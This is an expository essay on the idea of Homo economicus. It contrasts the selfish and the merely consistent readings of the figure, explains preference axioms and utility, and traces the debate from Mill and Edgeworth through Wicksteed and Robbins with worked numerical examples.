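# Homo economicus: selfishness, neutrality about ends, and the test by prediction

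## Two meanings of Homo economicus

Homo economicus, or economic man, is the idealised person whom economists put into their models in place of real shoppers, workers and investors. The Latin name is a play on *Homo sapiens*. An economist gives this figure a set of wants and a limited budget, assumes it picks what it likes best among the things it can afford, and works out from there what will happen to prices, wages or traffic.

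People use the name Homo economicus in two different senses. In the first, economic man is selfish. He wants as much as he can get for himself and cares about nobody else. In the second, he is only consistent, meaning that his choices fit together whatever his goals are. Much of the dispute over Homo economicus arises because critics attack the selfish version while economists defend the consistent one.

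The Italian economist Andrea Boitani (2026), in *Homo Economicus, Selfishness, Ethics and Economics*, calls *Homo economicus* "greedy" and "nasty", and defines it by its "rational individualist egoism". Hudík (2015) had already answered this kind of charge in *Homo Economicus and Homo Stramineus*. He argues that critics are attacking a straw man (*stramineus* is Latin for "made of straw"), because the standard model of the past hundred years specifies no motives at all. Gary Becker, who won the Nobel prize in economics for extending economic analysis to crime, discrimination and family life, made much the same point in his prize lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (Becker, 1992). He described his approach as "a method of analysis, not an assumption about particular motivations", and said the people in it could be "selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic".

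Hudík admits that a few important economists stated selfishness as their first principle, so the critics did not invent the selfish version. Schlicht, himself an economist, remarks that outsiders find it hard to see why economists "emphasize the selfishness motive so much", which suggests that the emphasis is real.

### Preferences, and the numbers that record them

The mathematics behind the consistent version begins with a preference, which ranks one option above another. In their textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) ask the reader to imagine a long questionnaire. For every pair of options, x and y, a person ticks one of three answers: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I regard them as equally desirable. The options can be anything, including tomorrow's weather or paintings in a museum the person will never visit. The answers record only the order of the options,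 so someone who loves x and hates y ticks the same answer as someone who slightly prefers x.

Write x ≽ y for "this person likes x at least as much as y". Economists then require two things of the answers.

- **Completeness:** for any two options, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. The person can always compare. If both hold, the person is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Someone who ranks cherries above blueberries and blueberries above strawberries must rank cherries above strawberries.

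The usual argument for transitivity is that it is easy to take money from someone whose preferences lack it. Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives the standard case. Suppose I prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, and I start with z. I will pay a small fee to swap z for y, another to swap y for x, and a third to swap x for z. I end up with z again, having paid three fees.

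Unlike preferences in ordinary talk, these preferences take in everything that bears on the choice. Most people would say that Bonnie preferred to go out with her friends but stayed at home because she had promised to babysit. Hausman points out that an economist would say she preferred to stay at home, because she had promised.

Once a ranking is complete and transitive, numbers can stand in for it. A utility function u assigns a number to each option so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. For a finite list of options the construction is easy. Take the option or options that the person ranks lowest and give them 1. Set them aside, find the lowest of what remains, and give those 2. Carry on until nothing is left. Completeness means that every option finds a place, and transitivity means that none lands in two places. (With infinitely many options the proof also needs a technical condition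 called continuity.)

Suppose someone ranks a first, b and c tied for second, and d last. The procedure assigns them 3, 2, 2 and 1. Osborne and Rubinstein assign 5, −1, −1 and −17 to a ranking of the same form, and those numbers work equally well because only their order matters, not the size of the gaps between them.

So a person who "maximises utility" is only choosing one of their highest-ranked available options. As Hausman puts it, utility indicates what people prefer and is never itself a thing they prefer.

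The model is supposedly neutral about ends because its construction never requires a reason for the ranking. Hausman allows that people who long for pain and suffering could satisfy the axioms. His character Peter would rather have a side dish of mouse droppings than one of carrots, and that preference breaks no rule by itself. Peter's preferences conflict only if he also prefers being healthy to being ill.

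### Three assumptions under one name

Economic man as he appears in textbooks, and in complaints about textbooks, usually combines three separate assumptions.

The first assumption is that the person is consistent, meaning that his or her choices fit one stable ranking of options. This assumption alone gives the consistency model. The second is that the person cares only about his or her own material gain. Adding that to consistency gives the self-interest model. The third is that the person knows everything relevant and can calculate without limit or effort.

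People easily slide from assuming consistency to assuming self-interest, and Hausman traces this to an ambiguity. Acting on one's interests can mean pursuing one's objectives, whatever they are, or pursuing one's own advantage. Everybody who acts on a preference does the first, but they need not be doing the second. Parents choosing shoes for a seven-year-old are thinking about the child's feet. A driver who shoots another driver in a fit of road rage is trying to harm somebody, and is hardly promoting his own welfare. Neither case violates completeness or transitivity.

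Working economists usually add an assumption to consistency, because consistency alone would let them predict very little about markets. Hausman (2023), in *Demand and Consumer Choice*, calls this assumption "acquisitiveness". Under it, consumers rank bundles of goods for their own consumption, want more of everything until they have had their fill, and don't consider other people's satisfaction in the ranking. On his account, adding this assumption takes economics from "rational man" to "economic man".

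Hausman's consumer may be acquisitive for an unselfish purpose, even though acquisitiveness looks selfish. An altruist could reasonably prefer five computers to four, for example, to sell the fifth and give the money away. Acquisitiveness therefore limits what people choose as consumers but not their ultimate aims. Hausman calls it a caricature of human behaviour that economists might defend as a first approximation.

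The assumption of unlimited knowledge and calculation is debated in a separate literature, and one can drop it while keeping the other assumptions. The people Becker describes, for instance, have imperfect memories and limited powers of calculation.

### Two drivers

Suppose two drivers live on the same street. The local station sells petrol at $3.50 a gallon and a station across town sells it at $3.00. Each driver needs ten gallons, so driving across town saves $5, ignoring the fuel used, and takes twelve extra minutes. One driver is saving for a yacht, and the other sends every spare dollar to a famine charity.

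Suppose also that each would give up twelve minutes for $4 but not for less, so each values an hour at $20. Then both cross town. If the gap between the stations narrows to 30 cents, the trip saves only $3 and both stay put. Both change their minds at a gap of 40 cents.

The model does not supply the $4 figure. An economist has to learn it by watching the drivers, and two real drivers might well differ. The consistency model lets the economist predict one choice from another. If a driver makes the trip when the gap is 50 cents, the model predicts that the same driver will make it when the gap is 60 cents, other things being equal.

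1. Going at 60 cents leaves the driver with $1 more than going at 50 cents, for the same twelve minutes. So the driver prefers going at 60 to going at 50.
2. The driver went at 50 cents, and so likes going at 50 at least as much as staying.
3. By transitivity, the driver prefers going at 60 to staying.

Besides consistency, the argument assumes only that the driver would rather have more money than less, other things equal. This holds whether the driver wants the extra dollar for a yacht or for famine relief.

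For the same reason, an economist who watches the pump learns almost nothing about either person. The receipts do not show which driver is which, or whether either would give to a collector at the door. If the government starts to refund part of every charitable gift, a saved dollar does more for famine relief, so the charity driver may cross town for a smaller discount, while the yacht driver has no reason to change. To predict that difference, the economist has to put the drivers' ends back into the model.

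The self-interest model correctly predicts what both drivers do at the pump, as the consistency model does, but it is wrong about one driver's motive. Its predictions fail later, when that driver sends a cheque to charity.

In *Fueling Alternatives*, Dorsey, Langer and McRae (2022) carried out a test of roughly this kind with real petrol stations. They used records from 105 drivers in southeast Michigan, each of whom had borrowed an identical car for about forty days in 2009 and 2010 while instruments logged routes and fuel. The economists scored each station on the driver's expected spending there, the extra minutes needed to reach it, and features such as its brand, and then estimated how heavily drivers weighed each factor. Dividing the weight on minutes by the weight on dollars gives the price that drivers put on their time. In the version published in 2025, that price is $19.73 an hour,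 or about 33 cents a minute.

The number is believable. The cheapest station within a minute of a driver's route saved about 3 cents a gallon, or 30 cents on ten gallons, so a one-minute detour came close to breaking even. Saving another 3 cents a gallon took three more minutes, which was not worth it at that value of time.

The equation has no term for what the drivers meant to do with the money, and the economists could estimate a value of time without one. But they had to give up the assumption that drivers had full information. Drivers responded about twice as much to a station's long-run average price as to its price that day, and a model that assumed full information gave badly biased estimates of the value of time.

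### Allowing any ends, judging none, predicting well

When economists say their model is neutral about what people want, they may be making any of three claims, which need different kinds of support.

The first claim is that the model allows any ends. This is a mathematical claim, and the way the utility function is constructed more or less settles it. The second is that economists pass no judgment on ends, a position that Lionel Robbins made famous in the 1930s. This is a claim about how economists behave, since an economist could use the consistency model and still disapprove of some ends. The third is that the model predicts well, which only observation can support. Milton Friedman later made predictive success the test of any economic model.

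The first two can be true while the third is false. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire online with 36 questions that compared nine holiday packages two at a time. The packages differed in city, hotel, food and price. The model permitted any taste in holidays, but only 15% of about 1,300 sets of answers were free of violations of transitivity. A quarter of the respondents violated transitivity when comparing three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order.

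The nine packages form 84 possible sets of three, and the median respondent was inconsistent on six of them, or about 7%. The questionnaire was long and tiring, which may explain some of the inconsistency, and people who learn that they have contradicted themselves tend to be embarrassed and revise their answers. A model that is wrong about 7% of the time may be good enough for many purposes, but it is still wrong, for reasons unrelated to generosity or greed.

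*Consumer choices with variations in item price, delay, and opportunity cost* (McKerchar and Mazur, 2022) describes a better-known example, similar to that of the two drivers. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether they would drive twenty minutes to save $5 on a purchase. Most said they would if the item cost $15, but most said they would not if it cost $125. The trip saves $5 and takes twenty minutes in either case, so anyone who ranks outcomes by money and time alone should give the same answer twice.

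A defender could reply that $5 off a cheap item and $5 off an expensive one are different outcomes, and that people may care about the difference, since the model allows any ends. But the same reply could explain away any inconsistency. Hausman imagines a man called Jack who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Splitting x into two options, "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z", removes the contradiction. If such splitting is always allowed, any pattern of choice counts as consistent, so the model rules nothing out.

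Hausman blocks the trick by borrowing a rule from the philosopher John Broome, which treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to have a preference between them. I think something of this kind is unavoidable, but it requires somebody to decide which differences are reasonable to care about, which is a modest judgment about ends.

Boitani rejects the appeal to prediction altogether. He argues that if people are not self-interested, models built on self-interest will get the allocation of resources wrong, and the policies drawn from them will be wrong too. A defender of the consistency model can accept all of this, because the objection is to the self-interest model. But the defender still has to say what goes into the utility function. Hudík concedes that anyone who applies the model to the real world must specify what people want, and that this added assumption probably provides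 almost all of the explanation.

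## From Mill's seeker of wealth to Edgeworth's egoist, 1836 to 1881

Nineteenth-century economists said what economic man wants. In an essay first published in 1836 and reprinted in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*, John Stuart Mill assumed that he seeks wealth. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Ysidro Edgeworth assumed that he is an egoist. Neither believed that real people are like this, and they had different reasons for assuming it.

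### Mill isolates a motive

Mill, a philosopher as well as an economist, thought economists could not experiment as chemists do. A chemist can test whether a substance matters to a reaction by repeating the reaction without it. To test whether trade barriers make a country richer, an economist would need two countries alike in everything except their trade barriers, and Mill saw no hope of finding such a pair. But he thought the separate causes at work in a country were easier to know than their joint effect. These causes include human desires, which people can learn a good deal about by examining their own minds. So Mill proposed to study one desire at a time and then combine the results.

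Mill wanted political economy, as economics was then called, to treat a person only as someone who wants wealth and can judge the best means of getting it. He made an exception for two other motives, the dislike of work and the wish to enjoy expensive things now, because they constantly hold back the pursuit of wealth. He set aside other desires because they interfere only occasionally.

Next, the economist works out what people would do if they acted only on these motives. Suppose weavers earn more in Massachusetts than in Lancashire (the example is not Mill's). A weaver with only Mill's motives weighs the extra pay against any extra toil and the pleasures he must give up while he saves for the fare. If the extra pay outweighs both, he sails. As others do the same, weavers become scarcer in Lancashire and more plentiful in Massachusetts, and the two wages converge until the remaining gap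 no longer justifies the trip.

Then the economist corrects the result by adding or subtracting the effects of what Mill called "disturbing causes". Some weavers, for example, will not leave their parents, and some could not bear to live abroad. Mill compared these causes to friction, which students of mechanics may at first have allowed for by guesswork and later learned to calculate. When a disturbing cause works through some desire other than the desire for wealth, it belongs to another science, and Mill warned that an economist who has studied nothing else will fail when he tries to apply economics.

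The comparison with facts comes last. Mill thought economic laws could not be discovered by collecting facts, but that facts were indispensable for checking them. If wages in the two places stay far apart, the gap may be the only sign that the economist has overlooked a cause or has reasoned from a minor part of the truth.

Mill took astronomy as his precedent for this procedure. A planet's forward motion alone would carry it off in a straight line, and the sun's pull alone would draw it into the sun. Astronomers had to know the law of each before they could explain an orbit. Mill thought we must likewise know how a person would act under each motive by itself before we can judge how he will act under all of them together. He added that no political economist was "ever so absurd" as to think that people are really made like this. The assumption can still be useful, as Euclid's geometry is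 useful even though real lines have some breadth.

Mill also limited political economy's conclusions to activities in which wealth is the "main and acknowledged end", and even there he doubted that anyone ever acts from the desire for wealth alone.

Mill's seeker of wealth is therefore close to the self-interest model, since he has no affections and no conscience. But Mill removed these to study one cause at a time, and he expected whoever applied the theory to put them back.

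In 1836 Mill also treated the desire for wealth as a cause that operates everywhere. Gillig (2017) argues in *J.S. Mill and the Universality of the "Desire of Wealth"* that Mill later gave up this view. In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill held that circumstances form people's characters, so mankind has no single character. On this view, particular societies produce the desire for wealth, which also affects what happens in them. Before Gillig, Samuel Hollander and Sandra Peart had read Mill as confining the assumption to the Britain and America of his own day, while Abraham Hirsch and Neil De Marchi had read him as making a universal claim. Gillig finds that Hirsch and De Marchi relied on the 1836 essay, and Hollander and Peart mostly on later works.

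### What people want wealth for

Nassau Senior, who held the chair of political economy at Oxford, quoted Mill's account at length in *Four Introductory Lectures on Political Economy* (1852) and rejected it. He thought the false assumption was unnecessary because a true one would serve. Where Mill had assumed that people want only wealth and costly enjoyment, Senior proposed assuming that all people want these things at all times, while allowing that they also want others. The economist can then conclude only that a labourer will take higher wages when he can get them if nothing interferes, not that he will certainly do so.

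Mill also allowed for interference, so this change may look small. Senior insisted on it because he thought imaginary premises make mistakes harder to catch. His example was Colonel Torrens, who imagined a world where only England and Cuba traded and concluded that a Cuban duty on English cloth would drain England of money and enrich Cuba. Senior thought that if Torrens had studied France's real trade barriers and found that they made France richer, he would have found the result so odd that he went back to look for the error. Odd results are expected in an imaginary world, so Torrens did not notice that he had forgotten how trade barriers affect the productivity of labour.

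Senior's version doesn't require people to be selfish either. He thought that everyone ultimately seeks happiness, and that almost everyone tries to increase it by means of wealth. A woman who would be happiest endowing a hospital needs money as much as a miser does, so both can want wealth, just as the two drivers both wanted cheap petrol.

T. E. Cliffe Leslie, an Irish economist who thought that economics should rest on history, complained that Mill's description of man as a seeker of wealth fits too many people. In an 1876 article in the journal *Hermathena*, he argued that "desire of wealth" is one name for many different wants. Moralists who condemn the love of wealth, he argued, are condemning the love of health, cleanliness, knowledge and art along with avarice and vanity. He thought economists make the same mistake when they treat these wants as a single force that drives industry.

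Leslie's point is about prediction as much as morals, because different wants have different effects. The robber baron of the twelfth century and the merchant he tortured may both have desired wealth. Good food, beer and tobacco induce most working men to work, Leslie wrote, and lead other people into begging and crime. A passion for owning land was national in France but shared by only a limited number of people in England, and it raised the price of land above what the income from it would justify. An economist who knows only that people desire wealth cannot predict any of this. Hudík concedes that most of the explanation probably comes from the added assumption about what people want, which is close to Leslie's complaint.

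Leslie also attacked the two motives that Mill had kept. He said that the wish to enjoy luxuries now is one of the strongest reasons for wanting wealth, and that dislike of work has led to many of the inventions that increase it. Mill could fairly reply to the first point that someone who spends everything on luxuries accumulates nothing, however hard he works for them. But Leslie then asked why an economist who admits two competing motives should not admit others, which is harder to answer. The love of distinction, for example, makes one man earn a fortune and another spend it. Before studying the particular society, an economist does not know whether to add this motive to the desire for wealth or subtract it, whereas an astronomer knows which way the sun pulls.

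That damages the third step of Mill's method, the correction. Leslie observed that if workers always moved to better pay, migration from Europe to America would have equalised wages on the two continents long before then. An economist can attribute the remaining gap to friction, and may be right. But unless somebody measures the friction separately, it can be used to explain a gap of any size. Leslie charged that economists had never measured it, and that phrases such as "making allowance for friction" protected their laws from scrutiny.

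### Edgeworth's first principle

Edgeworth assumed selfishness openly, writing that the first principle of economics is that "every agent is actuated only by ...". Amartya Sen criticized this sentence in 1977. Hudík accuses some critics of attacking a straw man, but they can at least cite Edgeworth.

Edgeworth then divided self-interested action into "contract", in which people act with the consent of those affected, and "war", in which they act without it. A shopkeeper who cuts prices without his rival's consent is at war in this sense. Together the two categories cover nearly everything that people do to one another, so they do not confine the principle of self-interest to one part of life. Edgeworth came closer to setting a limit in a later passage, where he doubted that moral considerations could carry much weight against self-interest in "war and trade".

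His simplest contract is a bargain between Robinson Crusoe, who pays wages, and Friday, who supplies labour. Any contract consists of two numbers, the amount of pay, x, and the amount of work, y. Crusoe's utility, which for Edgeworth was a quantity of pleasure, is P(x, y), and Friday's is Π(x, y). Pick a contract at random and some change will usually please both men. Friday might gladly work another hour for two more coconuts while Crusoe would gladly pay three. They make the change, and go on making changes until none is left that both would accept. Edgeworth called the line of contracts at which they could stop the *contract-curve*. Along it

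∂P/∂x · ∂Π/∂y = ∂P/∂y · ∂Π/∂x,

which means that both men would exchange a little more work for a little more pay at the same rate.

At each end of the curve, either Crusoe or Friday does no better than he would without a bargain. Between the ends every move helps one man and hurts the other, so self-interest alone does not determine where they will settle, but competition can. Suppose there are two identical employers and two identical workers, and the workers have secured nearly all the gain. One worker can then make a new deal with both employers that leaves all three better off. The other worker, now with no employer, has to offer better terms to get back in. As more employers and workers join, the range of possible settlements shrinks, and with an unlimited number on each side it shrinks to the ordinary competitive price.

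Egoism makes this much easier to work out. Each man cares only about his own utility, so we can tell whether he will accept a change by knowing whether it raises or lowers that utility, without knowing by how much. We also don't have to compare Crusoe's pleasure with Friday's. Edgeworth believed that such comparisons were possible, but he recognised that they require an extra dimension of measurement, needed for moral calculation but not for economic calculation. The argument about competition also relies on egoists having no scruples about leaving a partner without a deal.

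### A fraction for the other person

In a footnote, Edgeworth supposed that the two parties felt some sympathy for each other, as members of a household do. Crusoe would then try to maximise P + λΠ, his own utility plus a fraction λ of Friday's. Edgeworth called λ the "coefficient of effective sympathy". Friday, with his own coefficient μ, would maximise Π + μP. If λ is 0, Crusoe is a pure egoist, and if it is 1, he is a utilitarian who counts Friday's pleasure as heavily as his own.

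A small example, with numbers that are not Edgeworth's, gives an idea of what the coefficient does. Suppose that Crusoe and Friday have gathered 100 coconuts together and now have only to divide them. If they cannot agree, neither gets any. Let each man's pleasure be the square root of the number he receives, so that each extra coconut adds less than the one before. If Crusoe takes x coconuts, he is trying to make

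√x + λ√(100 − x)

as large as possible. He will want to go on taking coconuts until the pleasure he gains from a little more equals λ times the pleasure Friday loses by it:

1/(2√x) = λ/(2√(100 − x)), so that x = 100/(1 + λ²).

If Friday has the same fraction, his favourite division is the mirror image of Crusoe's.

| Fraction given to the other man | Crusoe's favourite division (Crusoe : Friday) | Friday's favourite division (Crusoe : Friday) | Crusoe's share in possible settlements |
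|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 : 0 | 0 : 100 | 0 to 100 |
| 1/3 | 90 : 10 | 10 : 90 | 10 to 90 |
| 1/2 | 80 : 20 | 20 : 80 | 20 to 80 |
| 3/4 | 64 : 36 | 36 : 64 | 36 to 64 |
| 1 | 50 : 50 | 50 : 50 | 50 only |

With the fraction at one half, a division of 90 to 10 cannot last. Crusoe himself would rather give Friday ten more coconuts, since that raises the total he is maximising from 11.07 to 11.18, and Friday would accept them. Any division that gives Crusoe between 20 and 80 could still be the outcome, because within that range each man wants a larger share. When the fraction reaches 1, both men are maximising the same sum, so they no longer disagree. Edgeworth stated the general result that as sympathy increases, the possible settlements narrow to the one with the greatest total utility.

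The final division is equal only because the two men get the same pleasure from the same number of coconuts. If Friday got twice as much pleasure as Crusoe from any given number, total pleasure would be greatest if he received 80. Two people who care fully about each other's pleasure may therefore still agree on very unequal shares. Edgeworth believed that people do differ in their capacity for pleasure. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, traces how Edgeworth tied this capacity to a being's place in the order of evolution, and ranked human races, sexes and classes as well as other species.

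All the Crusoes in the table fit the consistency model, but only the one whose fraction is 0 fits the self-interest model. Edgeworth thus showed, in the same book that states his first principle, how to drop selfishness and keep the mathematics. But someone must then find out the fraction and measure both men's pleasure on one scale.

### Impure egoists, and the use of pure ones

Edgeworth thought that real people belong in the middle of the table. He called the typical person of his century "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian", who counts a neighbour's happiness as a fraction of his own, and the fraction shrinks as the social distance between them grows. Edgeworth had been interested in this fraction before he wrote on economics. According to Baccini, his first book, published in 1877, proposed that physiologists look for the cause of sympathy in the brain.

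Edgeworth also saw that a man's conduct in the market can hide the fraction. A thorough utilitarian might decide that he does the most good by setting aside his benevolence towards competitors while he trades, and he would then be hard to tell from an egoist. Edgeworth's test was whether the man, in a cool moment and with the choice clearly before him, would sacrifice his own greatest happiness to that of others.

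Besides convenience, Edgeworth had another reason for starting with pure egoists. He expected trade unions and co-operatives to spread, and with them bargains that competition does not settle. The parties would need some principle for choosing among the possible settlements. Fairness seemed to him too vague, since people can call almost any division fair. But he noticed that the settlement with the greatest total utility always lies on the contract-curve, so two selfish bargainers could not both gain by moving away from it. If neither had a better claim than the other, they might accept it instead of leaving the result to chance.

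The coconut example supports Edgeworth's argument. If every division were equally likely, each man would get about 6.7 units of pleasure on average, while an even split gives each of them about 7.1 for certain. Two complete egoists would therefore do well to agree on the even split, which is also the division a utilitarian would choose.

Edgeworth thus assumed selfishness to show that selfish people, too, have a reason to accept a utilitarian arbitrator. Baccini describes how most later economists, beginning with Joseph Schumpeter, kept Edgeworth's tools but dropped the utilitarianism for which he had made them.

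## Wicksteed, Robbins and the claim of neutrality about ends, 1910 to 1935

Edgeworth used egoists because they made bargains easy to work out. Philip Wicksteed, an English economist and former Unitarian minister, argued in *The Commonsense of Political Economy* (1910) that business has no special connection with egoism. He thought people looked down on economics because they misunderstood what happens when two people trade. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins, a young professor at the London School of Economics, adopted much of this argument and edited the enlarged edition of the book, *The Common Sense of Political Economy* (1933). Robbins went on to claim that economics as a whole is neutral about ends.

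### Business without selfishness

Wicksteed began by attacking the phrase "economic motive", which writers of his day usually defined as the desire to possess wealth. Wealth, defined most broadly, consists of things people can exchange, and Wicksteed held that nobody can exchange the things they ultimately want. A concertgoer, for instance, can buy a ticket but not the enjoyment. Someone who wanted only wealth would therefore be like a man who collects tools but never wants to make anything with them.

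Some economists treated the desire for wealth as the motive for economic action and, as an extra precaution, also excluded altruistic motives. Wicksteed pointed out that these two rules contradict each other. A man may want wealth in order to give it away, so an economist who excludes altruists must ask why each person wants wealth, and is then no longer treating the desire for wealth as the motive. Wicksteed held that economists could either take as a fact how much each person will give for a thing and ignore the reasons, or look into the reasons and admit all of them.

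Wicksteed defined economic conduct by a relation between people, where others had defined it by a motive. Two people stand in a purely economic relation when each furthers the other's purposes only as a way of furthering his own, whatever his own may be. St Paul made tents in Corinth because he did not want to burden the churches. He presumably had little interest in what his customers did with their tents, but that did not make him selfish. In such a relation, a trader may be acting for the good of anyone except the person he is trading with. Wicksteed called this attitude "non-tuism", from the Latin *tu*, "you".

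A housewife buying potatoes is thinking about the same family and the same appetites as when she serves the potatoes at dinner. Wicksteed thought it absurd to call her an egoist at the market stall and an altruist at the table. The difference is that at the stall she is dealing with someone other than the family she is thinking about.

Wicksteed's best case is the trustee, who manages property for another person and gains nothing by it. Trustees often drive harder bargains than they would on their own account, because their motive is unselfish. An owner who likes his tenant can forgive a week's rent, because the loss is his own, but a trustee who did the same would be giving away an orphan's money. Wicksteed noticed a similar difficulty among people who run charities. Some feel that a charity should not press anyone too hard, while others feel little better than fraudulent trustees if their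 good nature costs the fund money. They disagree about which other people to favour, and self-interest has little to do with it.

### What non-tuism rules out

Wicksteed denied that non-tuism amounts to egoism, even though most bargains involve only two people, and a trader who leaves out the other seems to be left with only himself. He argued that a businessman in the middle of a bargain is thinking about the bargain, not about himself or the other party. A chess player likewise thinks about protecting the king, and we don't call him selfish for it. To learn whether the businessman is selfish, we would have to look at the rest of his life, including what he does with the money he makes.

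This is a good answer to a charge about character, but it makes little difference to the mathematics. Non-tuism sets Edgeworth's coefficient of sympathy, λ, at 0, just as pure egoism does. Crusoe's utility may now represent the needs of an orphaned nephew instead of Crusoe's own pleasure, but if it ranks the possible contracts in the same order, he will make Friday the same offers. Wicksteed changed what economists may conclude about the people who bargain without changing Edgeworth's account of the bargain.

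Non-tuism is therefore a narrow restriction on motives. It excludes only goodwill or ill will toward the other party in a given transaction. Wicksteed's housewife breaks it if she buys from a stall-keeper because his child has a dimpled smile, or avoids a rival stall-keeper because his showy prosperity annoys her. The consistency model does not include this restriction, so an economist who wants it has to add it, and it will be truer of some markets than of others.

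Wicksteed thought pure non-tuism was rare. He saw that business tends to create the concern for the other party that non-tuism leaves out. A doctor who treats strangers for a fee has to study what they need, and gradually comes to care how they get on. The person who is paid develops this concern more easily than the customer, because he serves a particular purpose of the customer's, while the customer gives him money he could use for any purpose. Wicksteed thought this explained why patients often still feel indebted to a doctor whose bill they have paid in full.

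Wicksteed nevertheless defended studying the economic relation by itself, and compared it to calculating the path of a projectile as if there were no air. No projectile follows that path, but gravity still acts on it in air, so the calculation gives a real part of the motion. Mill had made a similar comparison with astronomy, but he isolated one desire, whereas Wicksteed isolated one kind of dealing between people who might have any desires.

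Wicksteed did not conclude that trade does good, since it will serve a gin-palace or a slave trader as readily as a hospital. A high price does not show an urgent need either. A millionaire's agent might pay £50 for one more ruby on the binding of a manuscript, and Wicksteed calculated that the same sum would buy 24,000 red herrings at a halfpenny each.

### Robbins takes valuations as given

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) defined economics as the study of behaviour "as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Economists then usually defined it as the study of the causes of material welfare. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, quotes Robbins's later recollection of why he gave up that definition. While preparing lectures on the economics of war for army officers, he found that nothing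 he planned to say fitted it. Concerts and theatres did not fit it either. All of these activities involved scarcity. In one of Robbins's examples, Crusoe has too little wood for both a fence and good fires, and must decide how much to use for each. This is an economic problem whatever he wants the fence for.

In the second edition, of 1935, Robbins answered at length the complaint that economists imagine a world of people interested only in money and themselves, which he found "foolish and exasperating". He argued that economists take people's valuations as data and do not try to explain them. A valuation here means how much of one thing a person would give up for a little more of another. These people can be "pure egoists, pure altruists, pure ascetics, pure sensualists", although Robbins thought most people were a mixture.

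In Robbins's theory, a shopper may even care about the baker's happiness. Suppose a loaf costs 50 pence at one shop and 60 at a friend's, and the shopper would pay up to 20 pence extra to give the friend the business. (The figures are not Robbins's.) He buys from the friend at 60 and would go elsewhere if the friend's price rose above 70. The friend's happiness affects his valuation just as a better crust would. Robbins allows a concern that Wicksteed had placed outside the purely economic relation.

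Robbins treated economic man as a device for exposition. To show how a market arrives at a single price, an economist can conveniently begin by assuming that everyone buys from the cheapest seller. This assumption means only that the buyer's relations with sellers are not among his ends. He may be buying for himself, for friends or for a charity, and a man may sell his labour to the highest bidder to support a philanthropic institution. Robbins repeated Wicksteed's point that trustees show this impersonal attitude in its purest form. Once the device has served its purpose, the economist drops it and returns to people with mixed motives.

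Robbins tried to show that the conclusions of economics hold without economic man. His example is a small bounty, or subsidy, on producing some article. Suppose the article is pottery, potters earn £40 a month, miners earn £50, and the same people could do either job. Those who would give up more than £10 a month to stay out of the mine make pots, and the rest dig. If a bounty raises potters' earnings to £42, miners who would give up between £8 and £10 a month to avoid the mine switch to pottery, and the output of pots rises. The example works as long as people care about money to some degree, even if they also care about other things. Robbins added that a very small bounty might move nobody, because people don't respond to changes they hardly notice.

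The example is persuasive, but it depends on holding everything else that people value fixed. Potters who were proud of living by their craft might like the work less once they lived on a subsidy. A potter who wants just enough money each month to repair a chapel roof could make fewer pots when each one brings in more. With enough potters like him, output would fall. So the theory allows any ends, but the prediction that a bounty raises output holds only for some of them.

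### Rational as consistent, rational as right

The first edition of Robbins's *Essay* said little about whether economists assume that people are rational. The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson criticized him for this, and in 1935 he replied by distinguishing the meanings of "rational".

In everyday talk, "rational" sometimes means ethically right. Robbins denied that economists assume people are rational in this sense. He followed the German sociologist Max Weber, who held that a social scientist can treat other people's value judgments as facts without sharing them. To explain the price of gin, an economist needs to know that people want gin but does not need to approve. If economists called only right conduct rational, their theory would apply only to people whose aims they endorsed, so Robbins needed to keep rationality separate from ethics.

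"Rational" can also mean consistent, and economics does use this assumption. In full equilibrium a buyer cannot gain by rearranging his purchases, which requires his preferences to be transitive. But Robbins thought economics covered inconsistent people too. Comparing everything with everything else takes time, so it may be sensible to leave small inconsistencies alone. Voters often want both the cheapest possible goods and tariffs on imports, and an economist can still explain the consequences.

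Robbins put perfect consistency in the same class as perfect foresight. Economists assume both at certain stages to study one tendency in isolation, without believing that the world is like that. The many inconsistent answers to the holiday questionnaire would probably not have worried him. But he did insist on purpose, since without it there would be no means or ends to study. He also thought that an outside observer could not understand choice from behaviour alone, a view that Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference soon challenged.

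### Does economising bring in an end of its own?

Amos Witztum, in *Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011), argues that Robbins is less neutral about ends than he seems. Robbins ignores ends by concentrating on keeping costs down. Witztum thinks this implies an end, having as much wealth or as many means as possible, and that this end is not ethically neutral.

An economist who finds the cheapest way for a hermit to mend his roof assumes that the hermit would like to keep what he saves, but a hermit may regard possessions as a burden. Robbins could reply that cost means the other things a person could have done with the same means, as valued by that person. If the hermit has no other use for his timber, using all of it costs him nothing, and he has no economic problem to solve. Witztum's wording leaves room for this reply, since he says that the analysis suggests wealth as an end implicitly,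 not inherently.

The objection is stronger against economic man, the figure who always buys in the cheapest market. Robbins wanted economists to use him cautiously in exposition and then drop him, but they often keep him. The acquisitiveness that Hausman describes is a standard part of the theory of demand.

Witztum also argues that Robbins assumes people's actions will always fit together, whatever their ends. Competitive prices are supposed to coordinate these actions by showing what people give up elsewhere when they use a resource in one way, so Robbins leaves out coordination by co-operation. Wicksteed had described such co-operation, saying that northern artisans who paid for their own meeting-house out of their savings would love it, but would love it more if they had also done the stone and timber work themselves. Robbins could add the pleasure of building to each artisan's valuations.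 But that pleasure depends on the others turning up too, and a theory in which each person responds separately to prices does not explain how they manage that.

Laera (2025), in *Value neutrality and the question of ends in teleological economic definitions*, argues that economists should assess ends as well as means. He traces Robbins's position to the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who held that reason cannot judge ultimate ends, so that a monk's poverty is neither more nor less rational than the riches of Croesus. Laera objects that this is a contestable view of what reason can do, so economists who adopt it are not neutral.

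Robbins does not need such a strong view. He could make the weaker claim that training in economics gives nobody special authority over ends. In his 1935 preface he agrees that economics by itself solves none of the important problems of life, and he calls an economist who is only an economist, and not a genius, "a pretty poor fish".

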